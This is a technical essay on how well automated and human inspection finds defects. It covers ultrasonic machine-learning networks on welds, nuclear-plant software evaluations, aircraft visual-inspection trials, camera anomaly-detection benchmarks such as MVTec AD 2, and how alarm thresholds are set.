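The survey led to NASA's first written method for such studies. Parker and colleagues call for at least ten inspectors who represent the people doing the work, a separate a90/95 for each, and a published false-call rate. The standard size is now set so that 90% of inspectors should succeed, down from 95%. Parker and colleagues expected these rules to enter the next revision of NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023), which came out that August.

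### One network, three specimens

Software that learns from examples depends on representative defects for both training and testing. For example, in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) from Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge National Laboratories trained a neural network on ultrasonic images of saw cuts in one steel plate and tested it on two other specimens.

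| | Training specimen | Second specimen | Third specimen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Welded plate | Welded pipe | Pipe welded to a valve |
| Defects | 4 saw cuts | 4 saw cuts, 3 cracks | 3 cracks |
| Flaw images caught | | 262 of 270 | 0 of 128 |
| Clean images flagged | | 0 of 327 | 0 of 352 |

On the third specimen the network was still 73% accurate, because 73% of the images were clean.

A network trained on saw cuts can recognise some cracks. An earlier round of the work used the same specimens, and *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023) breaks down its results by defect. The network, trained on the same plate, caught between 83% and 100% of the images of each crack in the second specimen, but 31% overall in the third. The cracks in the third specimen lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the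 sound had to cross the weld, which weakened the echo and added noise.

Crack size is a poor explanation for the network's misses on the third specimen, although Sun and colleagues also suggest that its cracks were relatively small. The largest was 70 mm long and went two-thirds of the way through the wall, yet the network detected it in only 16% of its images. The network detected the second specimen's smallest crack in every image, although that crack was 11 mm long and went only 15% of the way through the wall.

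Adding similar training data did not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues added a second plate with four more saw cuts, detection in the third specimen rose to 95%, but the network also flagged half of the clean images. Detection also failed when the equipment changed. A network trained with the sound beam at 45 degrees caught none of the same saw cuts at 60 or 70 degrees.

Elen and colleagues also tried data augmentation, adding copies of the training images that they had shifted sideways, filtered, or altered by changing the signal strength or adding noise. They report results for a separate anomaly detector, not for the network that failed on the third specimen. They measured the chance that the detector scores a random flaw image above a random clean one, where 50% is guessing. Augmentation appears to have raised this from a range of about 60–98% to 97–99.9%. It can prepare a network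 for a weaker signal or a noisier scan, but these alterations don't turn a saw cut into another kind of flaw or move it to the other side of the weld.

Neither headline result is a miss rate for cracks in general. The 270 flaw images came from only seven defects, and finding all seven would show only that the probability of detection is at least 65%, at 95% confidence. The miss rate also depends on the mix of defects. If 10% of the cracks in service resembled those in the third specimen and the rest resembled the defects in the second, the network would miss about 13% of them (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100%), whereas a trial using only the second specimen would have given a miss rate of 3%.

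### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when test data share something with the training data that future inspection data will not. A scanner records many closely spaced slices of each crack, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If a developer shuffles all the slices and sets some aside for testing, most of the test images will be near-copies of training images.

Keeping each defect entirely in either the training set or the test set helps, but may not be enough. Sun and colleagues trained a network on the three cracks in the second specimen, and it caught 92% of the images of saw cuts in the same pipe. In the other three specimens, it caught 20%, 2% and none. The network had probably learned features of that pipe along with features of defects. Sun and colleagues suggest not splitting one specimen between training and testing.

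Virtual flaws can cause a less obvious version of this problem. Virkkunen and colleagues made 20,000 training images from three cracks in one weld, then tested the network on 200 new images, 86 of which had cracks derived from the same three. They also pasted clean patches into some images so that the network could not succeed by spotting signs of pasting. The network found every crack with no false calls and beat three experienced inspectors, a result they called superhuman. They acknowledge that three cracks are clearly too few to represent natural variation and that the network should not be expected to work on cracks in general.

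A cross-dataset test is a better guide. Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, trained several kinds of model on about 500 labelled samples from one of four weld specimens and tested them on the other three. The models used compact features of the ultrasonic signals, and the researchers report that the method generalised well. This suggests that careful data preparation can make learned systems less brittle, at least within one inspection procedure. Results from such a test are most useful when reported separately for each specimen, because a good average can hide one specimen where the system finds no defects.

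### Worst cases for a learned system

In a traditional qualification, engineers often test a small number of "worst-case" defects, such as cracks at a bad angle to the beam. If the inspection finds these, they can argue from physics that it will also find easier ones. This argument works when the same physics makes a defect hard for everyone to find.

A learned system can also miss a defect that gives a clear signal because its training set had few like it. Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error over all the examples. If 10 of 1,000 flaw images show an unusual type of defect, a network that misses all ten can still detect 99% of the flaws, so training does little to make it learn that type. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) therefore says in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) that flaw types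 under-represented in training may count as worst cases, alongside the physically difficult ones. ENIQ added this guidance to the latest issue of its general methodology (2026).

Someone has to count the training examples by defect type, position and inspection setup, and then test the combinations with low counts. An inspector's sense of what is difficult won't identify those combinations.

ENIQ also expects more false calls to be the first sign that a system is handling unfamiliar data, because clean data are much more common than defects. The transfer tests give reason not to rely on this sign, since the network missed every flaw image on the third specimen without making any false calls.

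### Is testing on simulated defects circular?

One objection to testing with simulated cracks is that a simulator is built on its makers' assumptions about how cracks reflect sound. If engineers use those same assumptions to design the inspection, or train a network on the simulator's output, success on simulated cracks may only show that the inspection and the simulator share those assumptions.

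The usual answer is to check the simulator against measurements. The project *Validation of Ultrasound NDE Simulation Models* is building a database of real inspections with different probes, materials and defects for this purpose. It also aims to give simulated signals realistic noise from the material's structure. ENIQ asks developers to disclose any simulated or augmented training data, and suggests varying the parameters systematically to show that the simulated data are representative. It also treats a blind trial on unseen data as an important final check. These checks largely answer the circularity objection, provided the final trial includes physical defects that nobody used to build or tune the simulator.

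The check also has to cover how much the signals vary, because the weakest ones cause most misses. Xia and colleagues checked their X-ray simulator against measured film density, but agreement on average is little evidence that the weakest signals are realistic. Suppose an inspection has an alarm threshold of 200 units, and 3 mm cracks give an average signal of 300. If the signals have a standard deviation of 40, the inspection misses 0.6% of these cracks. If real cracks have the same average but a standard deviation of 80, it misses about 11%. A simulator that matched the average but had the smaller standard deviation would understate the miss rate by a factor of 17.

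Estimating that scatter takes many physical cracks, which the engineers were already short of. Validation also covers only the kinds of crack that someone has made or collected. If a plant develops a new form of cracking, that form will be missing from both the simulator and the specimens engineers used to validate it.

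## What automated ultrasonic inspection misses

### Box on dissimilar-metal welds

Nuclear plants use dissimilar-metal welds to join parts made of different alloys, such as a steel nozzle and a stainless steel pipe. Technicians scan these welds at many beam angles because different cracks reflect best at different angles, and an analyst has to review the data from each angle separately. Several companies are developing software to help. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Elen and colleagues tested Box, a pre-trained machine-learning system made by the Finnish company Trueflaw.

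They ran Box on scans of mockups, which are replicas of the joint with known flaws. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks, which form under repeated heating and cooling, and a few were notches eroded with sparks. The team scanned the welds from both sides, following the procedure that produced Box's training data. They excluded scans of cast stainless steel because no suitable procedure existed. These conditions were much easier for the software than those in the transfer tests, where a network trained on one plate missed every crack in another specimen.

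A Level III inspector compared each indication that Box reported with the known flaws. One indication per flaw counted as a detection. The inspector discarded repeat indications of the same flaw and any indication with a size of zero, and counted the rest as false calls. In one example file, Box reported six indications for two flaws, and the inspector discarded four of them. An analyst using Box would therefore have to review more indications than were scored. But a few very small indications counted as false calls although they seemed to come from real flaws.

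The version of Box that the laboratory received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 of 40. Its precision, the share of counted indications that were real flaws, was 0.44. That implies about 84 indications (37 / 0.44), about 47 of them false calls. Elen and colleagues also list a "false call probability" of 44%, which seems to be the precision figure repeated, since about 56% of the counted indications were false.

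An exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs between two values of p, the true rate:

- the lower limit is the p at which 37 or more hits in 40 would happen 2.5% of the time, which is 79.6%
- the upper limit is the p at which 37 or fewer hits would happen 2.5% of the time, which is 98.4%

Elen and colleagues give slightly higher bounds of 81.5% and 99.2%. The one-sided lower bound, which engineers use for a90/95, is 81.7%, so the test does not support 90% POD at 95% confidence. Demonstrating that POD with three misses would take at least 76 flaws. The interval should be wider still if the team scanned any of the flaws from both sides and counted them twice in the 40.

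The 92.5% is also an average over all the flaw sizes in the mockups. Until someone fits a curve of detection against flaw size, we can't tell from this result whether the three cracks Box missed were shallow or deep, which would matter a great deal to a plant. Elen and colleagues list probability of detection (POD) among the measures they still plan to review.

The false calls would be a bigger burden in service, because working welds contain far fewer flaws than mockups. If flaws were 20 times rarer and Box made the same number of false calls, only about one indication in 26 would be real. High false-call rates on these welds are not unique to learned software. In the PARENT trials, several new inspection techniques also had very high false-call rates on a small-bore dissimilar-metal weld, according to an NRC report.

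A newer version of Box, received in June 2025, found every flaw but made more false calls. A poster by Elen, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, reports the same pattern for models received in April and July. Just reporting weaker signals would also produce this pattern, so the newer model may be no better at telling cracks from noise.

Finding 40 out of 40 flaws supports a probability of detection (POD) of at least 92.8% at 95% confidence, so the miss rate could still be about 7%. The evidence that the newer version is better at finding flaws in general is also weak, because the two versions disagreed on only three flaws. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either version, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three favoured the newer version. The NRC scheduled an update on the evaluation for a public meeting in January 2026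 (NRC, 2026).

### Reactor-head cracks that analysts had missed

EPRI tested its reactor-head tool on recordings from a US plant where analysts had overlooked or misidentified cracks on the tubes' inner surface in several successive inspections. The tool flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region at every inspection. Most of the recordings came from an equipment setup that was rare in the training data, which raised the flag rate but caused no misses.

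This test used the same cracks for the software and the people, but EPRI chose the recordings because people had failed on them, which favored the software. A fair comparison would also include cracks that analysts had found, some of which the software might miss.

EPRI also tested the tool on more than five times the data required to qualify a procedure conventionally. The tool again flagged every flawed region, but flagged between 13% and 59% of the data. EPRI attributes the high rates to the specimens, which had many more flaws than a real reactor head. On a new head with 65 penetrations, the tool flagged less than 1% of the unflawed data.

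In all these tests, the tool succeeded if it flagged the right region. An analyst would still have to recognise the crack there, and the plant's analysts had already failed to do that with the same recordings. Flagging might help by directing attention to a small part of the record, but the combined miss rate of the tool and the analyst could be well above zero even if the tool flags everything it should.

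### Carbon-fibre parts with 36 inserts

Aircraft makers also use ultrasound to look for defects inside carbon-fibre parts, such as separated layers or foreign material trapped between them. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on two samples made by Spirit AeroSystems, a stepped plate with 24 plastic inserts and a panel with stiffeners and 12 inserts. The researchers, mostly from the University of Strathclyde, used a robot arm to roll an ultrasonic probe over the samples.

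The three models used different views of the data. An anomaly detector, trained only on defect-free material, flagged cross-sections it could not reconstruct accurately. An object detector drew boxes around suspected defects on a top-down map of the part. A slower volume model predicted how the signal from defect-free material should continue and marked points that differed from the prediction.

The researchers then compared three levels of automation. At Level 1, an operator reviews all the data with a model's suggestions. At Level 2, the system automatically accepts defects that the anomaly detector and object detector agree on, and a person settles the disagreements. At Level 3, the volume model settles the disagreements, and the person only supervises.

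| Arrangement | Misses among 36 defects | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, anomaly detector | 3 | 7 |
| Level 1, object detector | 0 | 4 |
| Level 1, volume model | 0 | 9 |
| Level 2, two models and a person | 0, if the person judges correctly | 11 sent to the person |
| Level 3, all three models | 0 | 0 |

At Level 2, the models disagreed about 14 areas, three of which contained real defects. No inspector judged these areas in the study, so the figure of zero misses at this level is based on the assumption that an inspector would judge them all correctly.

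Two of the anomaly detector's misses were inserts close to the back wall of the thickest part of the plate. The software removes the strong echo from the back wall before it looks for anomalies, and here it also removed part of the defect signal. The third was a 5 mm insert under a stiffener, which the scan did not fully capture because successive passes of the probe had not overlapped enough.

The object detector alone found all 36 defects, so adding the other two models at Level 3 removed its four false calls but did not prevent any misses. This makes Level 3 weaker evidence for combining models than it seems. The paper's headline improvement of up to 17.2% in F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) matches the gain over the volume model on the stiffened panel. The gain over the object detector was about 4 points on the plate and 8 on the panel.

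The combined arrangements would also miss any defect that both of the first two models miss, because the person or the volume model checks only where those two disagree. This never happened in the test because the object detector found every defect, so the results provide no estimate of how often it would happen with defects that are harder to detect.

Finding 36 out of 36 defects supports a probability of detection of 92% at best. That figure assumes the 36 defects were independent, but the plate's 24 inserts were all 6 mm squares, arranged in pairs with the same depth and material thickness. The test was also not blind, because the researchers chose one setting of the software that removes the back wall so that it would keep defects up to 20 by 10 mm, the size of the largest inserts. They propose testing natural defects next, such as porosity (clusters of tiny voids). Operators usually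 recognise porosity by a weaker back-wall echo, but the anomaly detector is not given that echo.

Tunukovic and colleagues report that Level 3 analysis took 94 seconds for the plate and 57 seconds for the panel. They say an operator needs about 40 minutes to analyse a part roughly twice as large, and over an hour more if it has defects. This comparison gives only a rough estimate of the possible time savings, because they did not time anyone on these two samples.

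### Early comparisons with inspectors

Software was outperforming inspectors in some ultrasonic tests long before today's neural networks. In a 2001 US Air Force study, a neural network searched for cracks around holes in aircraft structures. It found more cracks than inspectors who read the data manually, made fewer false calls and took less time.

In the best-known later comparison, a 2019 test, the network built by Virkkunen and colleagues beat three experienced inspectors on images derived from three cracks. The inspectors' a90/95 values were 2.7, 3.0 and 5.6 mm. The network found every crack, so the researchers used the smallest crack in the test, 0.9 mm, in place of a calculated a90/95. One inspector made 36 false calls. The inspector with the a90/95 of 5.6 mm made only two, which suggests that this inspector was reluctant to report anything doubtful.

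The researchers had earlier given a similar test to nine people on a Level III ultrasonic course. They excluded one for making too many false calls. Most of the others had an a90/95 between 1 and 2.5 mm, and the best reached 1 mm, close to the network's 0.9 mm. The comparison is rough because the earlier test used different images, but the network's large advantage in 2019 may be partly due to which three inspectors took part.

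The inspectors also had less information than in a real inspection of a difficult weld, which would usually provide cross-sections from several beam angles rather than one. In *Virtual round robin 2*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama (2023) sent inspectors recorded scans of dissimilar-metal welds to analyse. They had done the same in an earlier exercise, with data from only one channel. This time the scans covered many angles, and the false-call rate was significantly lower. The researchers attribute the drop to the richer data, but only five sets of results came back, compared with 18 in the earlier exercise, so the difference could partly reflect who took part.

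They also ran a machine-learning model on the new scans. It was not optimised for this data, and they caution against treating its results as a measure of what machine learning can do.

Since 2019, the technology has moved from research into approved inspections. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) reported that the Swedish Qualification Centre had qualified a system from Trueflaw and EPRI for inspecting reactor-head penetrations. The system works alongside human experts.

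### Blind trials of people

*Link Between RI-ISI and Inspection Qualification* (Shepherd, Goujon and Whittle, 2007), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, compared manual and automated scanning of the same defects. The researchers cut 33 slits, each 10 mm long and 0.5 to 2 mm deep, into a cast iron plate. They chose cast iron because its ultrasonic noise would make the signals hard to distinguish from the background.

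Seven qualified operators scanned the plate by hand without knowing how many slits it had or where they were. A motorised scanner then recorded the plate with the same type of probe, and three other people independently analysed the recording. "Automated" here refers only to the scanning, because people made all the decisions. The totals below are sums of the published results for each slit.

| | Manual scanning | Automated scanning |
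|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 3 |
| Chances to find a slit | 231 | 99 |
| Slits found | 107 (46%) | 64 (65%) |
| Misses | 124 (54%) | 35 (35%) |
| Slits that nobody found | 9 | 11 |
| Detection rate at 10.0 to 12.4 decibels above noise | 66% | 100% |

Manual operators still missed a third of the slits whose signals were 10.0 to 12.4 decibels above the noise, or roughly three to four times its height. On the recorded scan, a slit appeared as a patch of colour on a map of the whole plate, and analysts could recognise its shape even when the signal was not much stronger than the noise. A manual operator sees only a trace that rises and falls as the probe moves, and may not notice that it keeps peaking at the same place. Some of the recorded scan's advantage could also come from the motorised scanner covering the plate in two directions, while the manual results came from one.

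The three analysts agreed on 32 of the 33 slits, so they missed almost exactly the same ones, and a second analyst added very little. They all worked from one recording, so they all missed any slit that left no clear trace in it. Manual operators varied much more. Each made a fresh scan, so one could find a slit that another had missed, and combining two operators' results raised detection from 66% to 94% in the same signal band.

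Depth did not reliably predict which slits people missed. All seven manual operators found the same 0.5 mm slit, but everyone in both groups missed the same 2 mm slit. Shepherd and colleagues expected people to do worse in a real plant, because the operators in this trial worked in a workshop and knew the plate contained defects.

In-service inspectors may rarely see a defect. *Human factors in POD modelling and use of trial data* (2009) gives the example of railway axles, where inspectors can miss a crack because they are unfamiliar with how it looks among the normal echoes from the axle's shape. Its proposed remedies include simulators that add real crack signals to axle data. It also describes using human-error data from two inspection trial programmes, PISC III and PANI III, to adjust estimates of the probability of detection (POD).

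Box's 92.5% detection rate does not show that it is better than the people who found 46% or 65% of the Swedish slits, because Shepherd and colleagues deliberately made slits with weak signals, while Box was tested on mostly fatigue cracks in a different material. The 2019 comparison gave people and a learned system the same images, but those came from only three cracks. *Virtual round robin 2* also ran both on the same scans, but with a model that was not optimised for them. The Swedish trial used the same defects throughout, but it compared two ways of collecting data. Neither the Box evaluation nor the carbon-fibre study scored inspectors on its specimens. Asking several qualified analysts to read the Box scans blind, with and without the software's indications, would show whether the software finds cracks that they miss.

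## What automated visual inspection misses

Cameras usually replace human inspectors, who also miss many defects. Reviews of factory inspection commonly find error rates of 20% to 30%, with more misses than false alarms. In one experiment, inspectors missed about 15% of the defects in a complex product. That test was fairly easy because 30% of the items were defective, and people find defects more reliably when they see them often.

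### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

In early 1995, Sandia National Laboratories ran a trial for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a retired Boeing 737. Twelve working inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten tasks, using flashlights, mirrors and magnifiers. In one task, they examined panels that imitated a fuselage's riveted joints and contained cracks of known length. The rates below come from the counts in the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996).

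| Task | Defects | Overall miss rate | Best to worst inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation fuselage joints | 117 cracks | 51% | 31% to 80% |
| Tie-clips in the aircraft's roof | 24 cracked clips | 30% | 13% to 50% |
| Other parts of the aircraft | 64 flaws, nearly all cracks | 59% | 47% to 84% |

The figures for the joints leave out cracks at a rivet where the inspector had already reported another crack. The 59% for other parts of the aircraft is probably too low. Most of the 64 flaws were listed because at least one inspector had found them, and 13 were found by only one inspector each, so there were probably others that everyone missed. However, the FAA notes that many of the cracks were smaller than those airlines count on finding when they schedule inspections.

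The researchers used video of the joint inspections to separate two kinds of error. They counted a search failure when an inspector moved past a cracked rivet without pausing, and a wrong decision when the inspector paused for a closer look and then moved on. Search was the bigger problem, as inspectors noticed only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets. One inspector judged every suspicious rivet correctly but noticed only 48% of the cracked ones. Another noticed 49% but dismissed more than half of those, and so found only 20% of the cracked rivets.

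*Better Than Hit or Miss*, by Peters, Stone and colleagues, reports that teaching inspectors of metal castings to scan back and forth in rows increased the share of the surface they examined. The inspectors still had trouble telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones.

Experience with the aircraft helped inspectors find cracks in known trouble spots, but it could also narrow their attention. One inspector was so sure there was a crack in one spot that he fetched a magnifying glass to look for it, and missed a clearly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above. All twelve inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two, but only three reported another crack about five inches away. Some of the others may have seen it but not reported it, since one remarked that the whole frame would need repair anyway.

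Crack length predicted detection well on the imitation joints, where inspectors found half of the cracks that were 0.13 inches long (95% interval 0.12 to 0.14). For the varied cracks on the aircraft, the same calculation gave a length of 4.5 inches for finding half of the cracks (interval 2 to 72). One probability of detection (POD) curve for a whole aircraft would therefore be almost useless, and a camera system that inspects many different products has the same problem.

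### Classifiers trained on labelled defects

A classifier learns from images that people have labelled as good or defective. Its neural network processes the pixels through many layers and produces a score for "defective". During training, software compares each score with the label, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole set of images.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports results for four classifiers on MVTec AD, a widely used set of product photographs from the German software company MVTec. The best had an accuracy of 97.0% and a balanced accuracy of 94.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of good parts that the classifier passes. Neither figure is a miss rate, but together they imply one. About 23.5% of the images in the full dataset are defective,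 so if the test images had the same mix, the miss rate m and false-call rate f satisfy

0.235m + 0.765f = 0.030 and (m + f) / 2 = 0.056

This gives a miss rate of about 10.5% and a false-call rate of 0.7%. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 21% for the worst of the four classifiers. Another published score, the F1 averaged over good and defective images, fits these results for all four, which supports the assumed mix.

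These classifiers were trained on labelled examples of defects in the same products. A classifier is more likely to miss a type of defect that was rare in its training images, as with the ultrasonic networks, and it may not have learned to react to a type that was absent. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Benchmarks to Reality* that engineers can hardly identify every possible defect before production starts.

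### Anomaly detectors trained on good parts

An anomaly detector avoids this problem by learning only what good parts look like. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, describe a recent example from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It works as follows:

1. Software cuts each photograph of a good part into overlapping tiles. It also varies their brightness at random, to prepare for changes in lighting.
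2. A large vision network, which other researchers had already trained on general images, converts each small square of a tile into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
3. The software stores these descriptions in a memory bank and discards near-duplicates.
4. When a new part arrives, the software describes its squares in the same way and measures how far each description is from the nearest one in the bank. A large distance means that the square looks unlike anything on the good parts.
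5. The software marks squares whose distance exceeds a threshold, then joins broken lines and fills holes in the marked areas.

The researchers set the threshold using defect-free images that they kept out of the memory bank. They take the distance that 95% of the values in these images fall below and multiply it by about 1.3 to 1.5. Because this procedure uses no images of defects, it does not control the miss rate.

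Other anomaly detectors, like the one in the carbon-fibre study, flag whatever a network trained on good parts cannot reconstruct accurately.

SuperADD often missed very thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly. It measures distances for squares about 26 pixels wide in the original photograph, and a scratch two pixels wide fills less than a tenth of such a square. This may be why it missed thin lines while finding very small defects among rice grains and walnuts.

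It also had trouble detecting when something was missing, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or the contents of a vial. The empty space can look like ordinary background, which is already in the memory bank. MVTec calls a missing or misplaced object a logical anomaly, while scratches and dents are structural anomalies. Software needs a representation of what should be in the picture to catch a logical anomaly. A classifier could learn to recognise an empty vial from labelled examples if someone had thought to collect them.

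An anomaly detector also needs images of defect-free examples of the product it will inspect. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) trained a reconstruction model on one collection of products and tested it on two others without further training. Its image AUROC, the chance that it gives a random defective image a higher anomaly score than a random defect-free one, was 69% on MVTec AD and 51% on the other collection, compared with 50% for guessing.

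### From MVTec AD to MVTec AD 2

The original MVTec AD benchmark, from 2019, covers 15 types of object and surface. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues called it "nearly perfectly solved" in 2025. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models often differed by less than one percentage point on such benchmarks, too little for a meaningful comparison.

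Their replacement has more than 8,000 high-resolution images in eight scenarios, with transparent vials, overlapping walnuts, reflective metal and extremely small defects. *SuperAD* (2025), which describes the method SuperADD extends, mentions plastic contaminants, mixed with rice grains, that take up less than 0.1% of the image. The test images also include lighting absent from the training images. MVTec keeps the answers for the main test sets secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

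Liang and Osorio Rivera trained the same model, INP-Former, separately on each benchmark. Its image AUROC was 99.7% on the original MVTec AD but 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2. On the newer benchmark, it scored 52% for cans and 46% for wall plugs, no better than guessing. Part of the drop may come from shrinking each image to 392 pixels, which can erase a tiny defect. The winning entry in MVTec's 2025 challenge also built on INP-Former, but it cut the images into tiles to keep the detail.

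The challenge scores entries by pixel F1, which combines the share of defective pixels that the software marks and the share of marked pixels that are defective. SuperADD averaged 57.4% on the hidden test set with normal lighting and 54.4% on the one with mixed lighting. The 2025 winner scored 53.8% and 51.4%. The best scores among the older methods in the challenge's comparison were 21.8% and 16.7%. Scores also varied widely between objects. With normal lighting, SuperADD scored 88% on fabric and 12% on cans, where some of the defects are barely visible to people.

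### Why these scores are not miss rates

A factory needs to know how many defective parts get through. Pixel F1 doesn't measure this, because it gives more weight to larger defects. Suppose a test set contains one stain of 10,000 pixels and nine scratches of 100 pixels each. Software that marks only the stain finds 92% of the defective pixels but misses nine of the ten defects. If the software instead marks half of each defect, it misses none of them, even though it finds only 50% of the pixels.

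*RoBiS* (2025), which describes the runner-up in the 2025 challenge, gives F1 scores by image as well as by pixel. The table shows its results on the hidden set with normal lighting.

| Object | F1 by image | F1 by pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 61% | 2% |
| Vial | 85% | 49% |
| Fruit jelly | 87% | 54% |
| Rice | 72% | 64% |
| Sheet metal | 88% | 71% |
| Fabric | 84% | 87% |

The image score is closer to what a factory needs, but it still combines misses with false calls. If half the images were defective, software that rejected every part would have an image F1 of 67%, higher than the score for cans.

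AUROC has a different limitation. It measures how well the software ranks images from least to most suspicious, but a manufacturer has to set a threshold in that ranking. To see how much this matters, suppose the scores of good and defective parts both follow bell curves of the same width.

| Image AUROC | False-call rate the factory accepts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 2.3% | 3% |
| 99.7% | 0.1% | 21% |
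| 63.4% | 2.3% | 94% |

With the same excellent ranking, the miss rate varies greatly depending on how many good parts the factory is willing to reject. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and the calculation treats all defects alike.

Inspection models miss small defects more often than average. Liang and Osorio Rivera set a threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of the defect-free test images in the original MVTec AD dataset. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, 36% scored below the threshold and were missed, even though the model's AUROC was 99.7%. They seem to have used one threshold for all 15 products, whereas a factory would normally set one for each, so the miss rate in practice could be lower. But a buyer who saw only the AUROC would not know that the model missed so many small defects.

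### Lighting and the camera

Software cannot find a defect that the camera failed to capture. *ISP-AD* (2025) describes a screen-printing process whose inspection needed three lighting arrangements. Most scratches in the transparent top layer showed up only under bright-field lighting, which reflects off the surface directly into the camera. Printing defects needed dark-field lighting, which comes in at a shallow angle, and pinholes needed light from behind. A station with only one of these arrangements would miss whole types of defect. According to *ISP-AD*, most public datasets are biased towards ideal imaging conditions, which makes detectors look more useful in factories than they are.

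Curved, shiny parts are especially hard to light. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) describes reflective blades on which glare can hide a defect or look like one. The remedy was to photograph the blades inside a tent that spreads the light evenly.

Lighting also changes after installation, as lamps age and stray light gets in. In Liang and Osorio Rivera's tests on MVTec AD 2, underexposed images lowered INP-Former's AUROC by about four points, while overexposed ones made little difference. These figures are rough, because each object had only 4 to 12 good images per lighting condition. Newer methods are less sensitive to lighting. When it varied, pixel F1 fell by almost half for EfficientAD, an older method, and by about 5% for SuperADD, a newer one.

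### Why factories rarely know their miss rate

Factories rarely publish miss rates for their inspection cameras, and many probably don't know them, because parts with missed defects ship with the good ones. For castings, Peters and colleagues say undetected surface defects lead to extra rework or, worse, customer returns.

What happens after the inspection determines which misses ever come to light:

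| Inspection | What may reveal a miss | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on a circuit-board line | A later electrical test or a customer return | A weak solder joint that still conducts |
| Borescope, a camera on a thin tube, inside a jet engine | The next inspection or an overhaul | A crack in a part that the workshop scraps without examining |
| Drone photographs of a wind-turbine blade | A technician's close inspection, or a failure | A fine crack that nobody looks at again |

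Miss rates calculated from returns are too low because they leave out missed defects that nobody reports. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 parts, of which 200 are defective, and its camera misses 20 of them. If later tests and customers report five of those, the factory knows of 185 defects and calculates a miss rate of 2.7%, when the true rate is 10%. The reports may also arrive months later, after the product or the camera settings have changed.

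Rechecking passed parts is slow when defects are this rare. Only about one passed part in 5,000 would be defective, so an engineer who carefully re-examined 1,000 of them would have an 82% chance of finding no defects. Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish their miss rates, since customers could use them to work out how many bad parts to expect.

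## Setting the alarm threshold and the inspection interval

A machine's miss rate depends partly on where engineers set the alarm threshold, the signal level above which the machine flags a part. Lowering the threshold usually catches more defects but also produces more false calls. Where cracks grow slowly, planners can also schedule more frequent inspections, giving inspectors more chances to find a crack before it becomes dangerous.

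### Signal, noise and the ROC curve

A probe that measures the same flaw many times gives a spread of readings. Metal without flaws also gives a spread, because its grain structure returns small echoes. NTIAC's *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001), from a US defence information centre, explains the threshold by comparing these two spreads. Readings from a large flaw lie well above the noise, so a threshold between them separates the two. When the flaw is small, the spreads overlap, so a high threshold misses flaws and a low one turns noise into false calls.

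Suppose the noise from good parts follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and signals from defective parts follow one of the same width with a mean of 3.53. A threshold of 1.88 catches 95% of the defective parts and flags 3% of the good ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false-call rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which grew out of radar work in the 1940s. The AUROC scores of the camera benchmarks are the areas under such curves.

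Changing the threshold moves the machine to a different point on its curve, but raising the curve requires a better sensor or better software. The newer version of Box that Elen and colleagues tested may only be at a different point on the same curve as the older one.

An ROC curve, like any measured miss rate, depends on the defects in the test. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* calculates the curve for one hypothetical inspection with three mixes of crack sizes and gets three clearly different curves.

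### Twenty defects in 100,000 parts

Suppose the machine inspects 100,000 parts, of which 20 are defective. It detects 95% of the defects, so it flags 19 and passes one. It also flags 3% of the 99,980 good parts, or about 2,999. The reviewer receives about 3,018 flagged parts, of which roughly one in 160 is defective.

Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* gives a similar example, with a 90% detection rate, a 10% false-call rate and three defects per 1,000 parts. Fewer than 3% of the alarms are real. The page calls the ROC curve "hopelessly ineffective" for modern inspection because it leaves out prevalence. It argues that radar operators could ignore prevalence because bombers flying in formation towards the coast were probably hostile, whereas defects are rare. The curve can't show what share of alarms will be real, but it does show which combinations of detection rate and false-call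 rate are possible, and an engineer can use prevalence to choose between them.

### The cheapest threshold

Let C_miss be the cost of passing a defective part and C_false the cost of flagging a good one. Among parts that give a signal s, the number of defective ones is proportional to p × f₁(s), where p is the prevalence and f₁ is the height of the defect curve at s. The number of good ones is proportional to (1 − p) × f₀(s), where f₀ is the height of the noise curve. Flagging is cheaper than passing when the expected cost of the misses it prevents exceeds the expected cost of the false calls it makes:

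f₁(s) / f₀(s) > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_false / C_miss)

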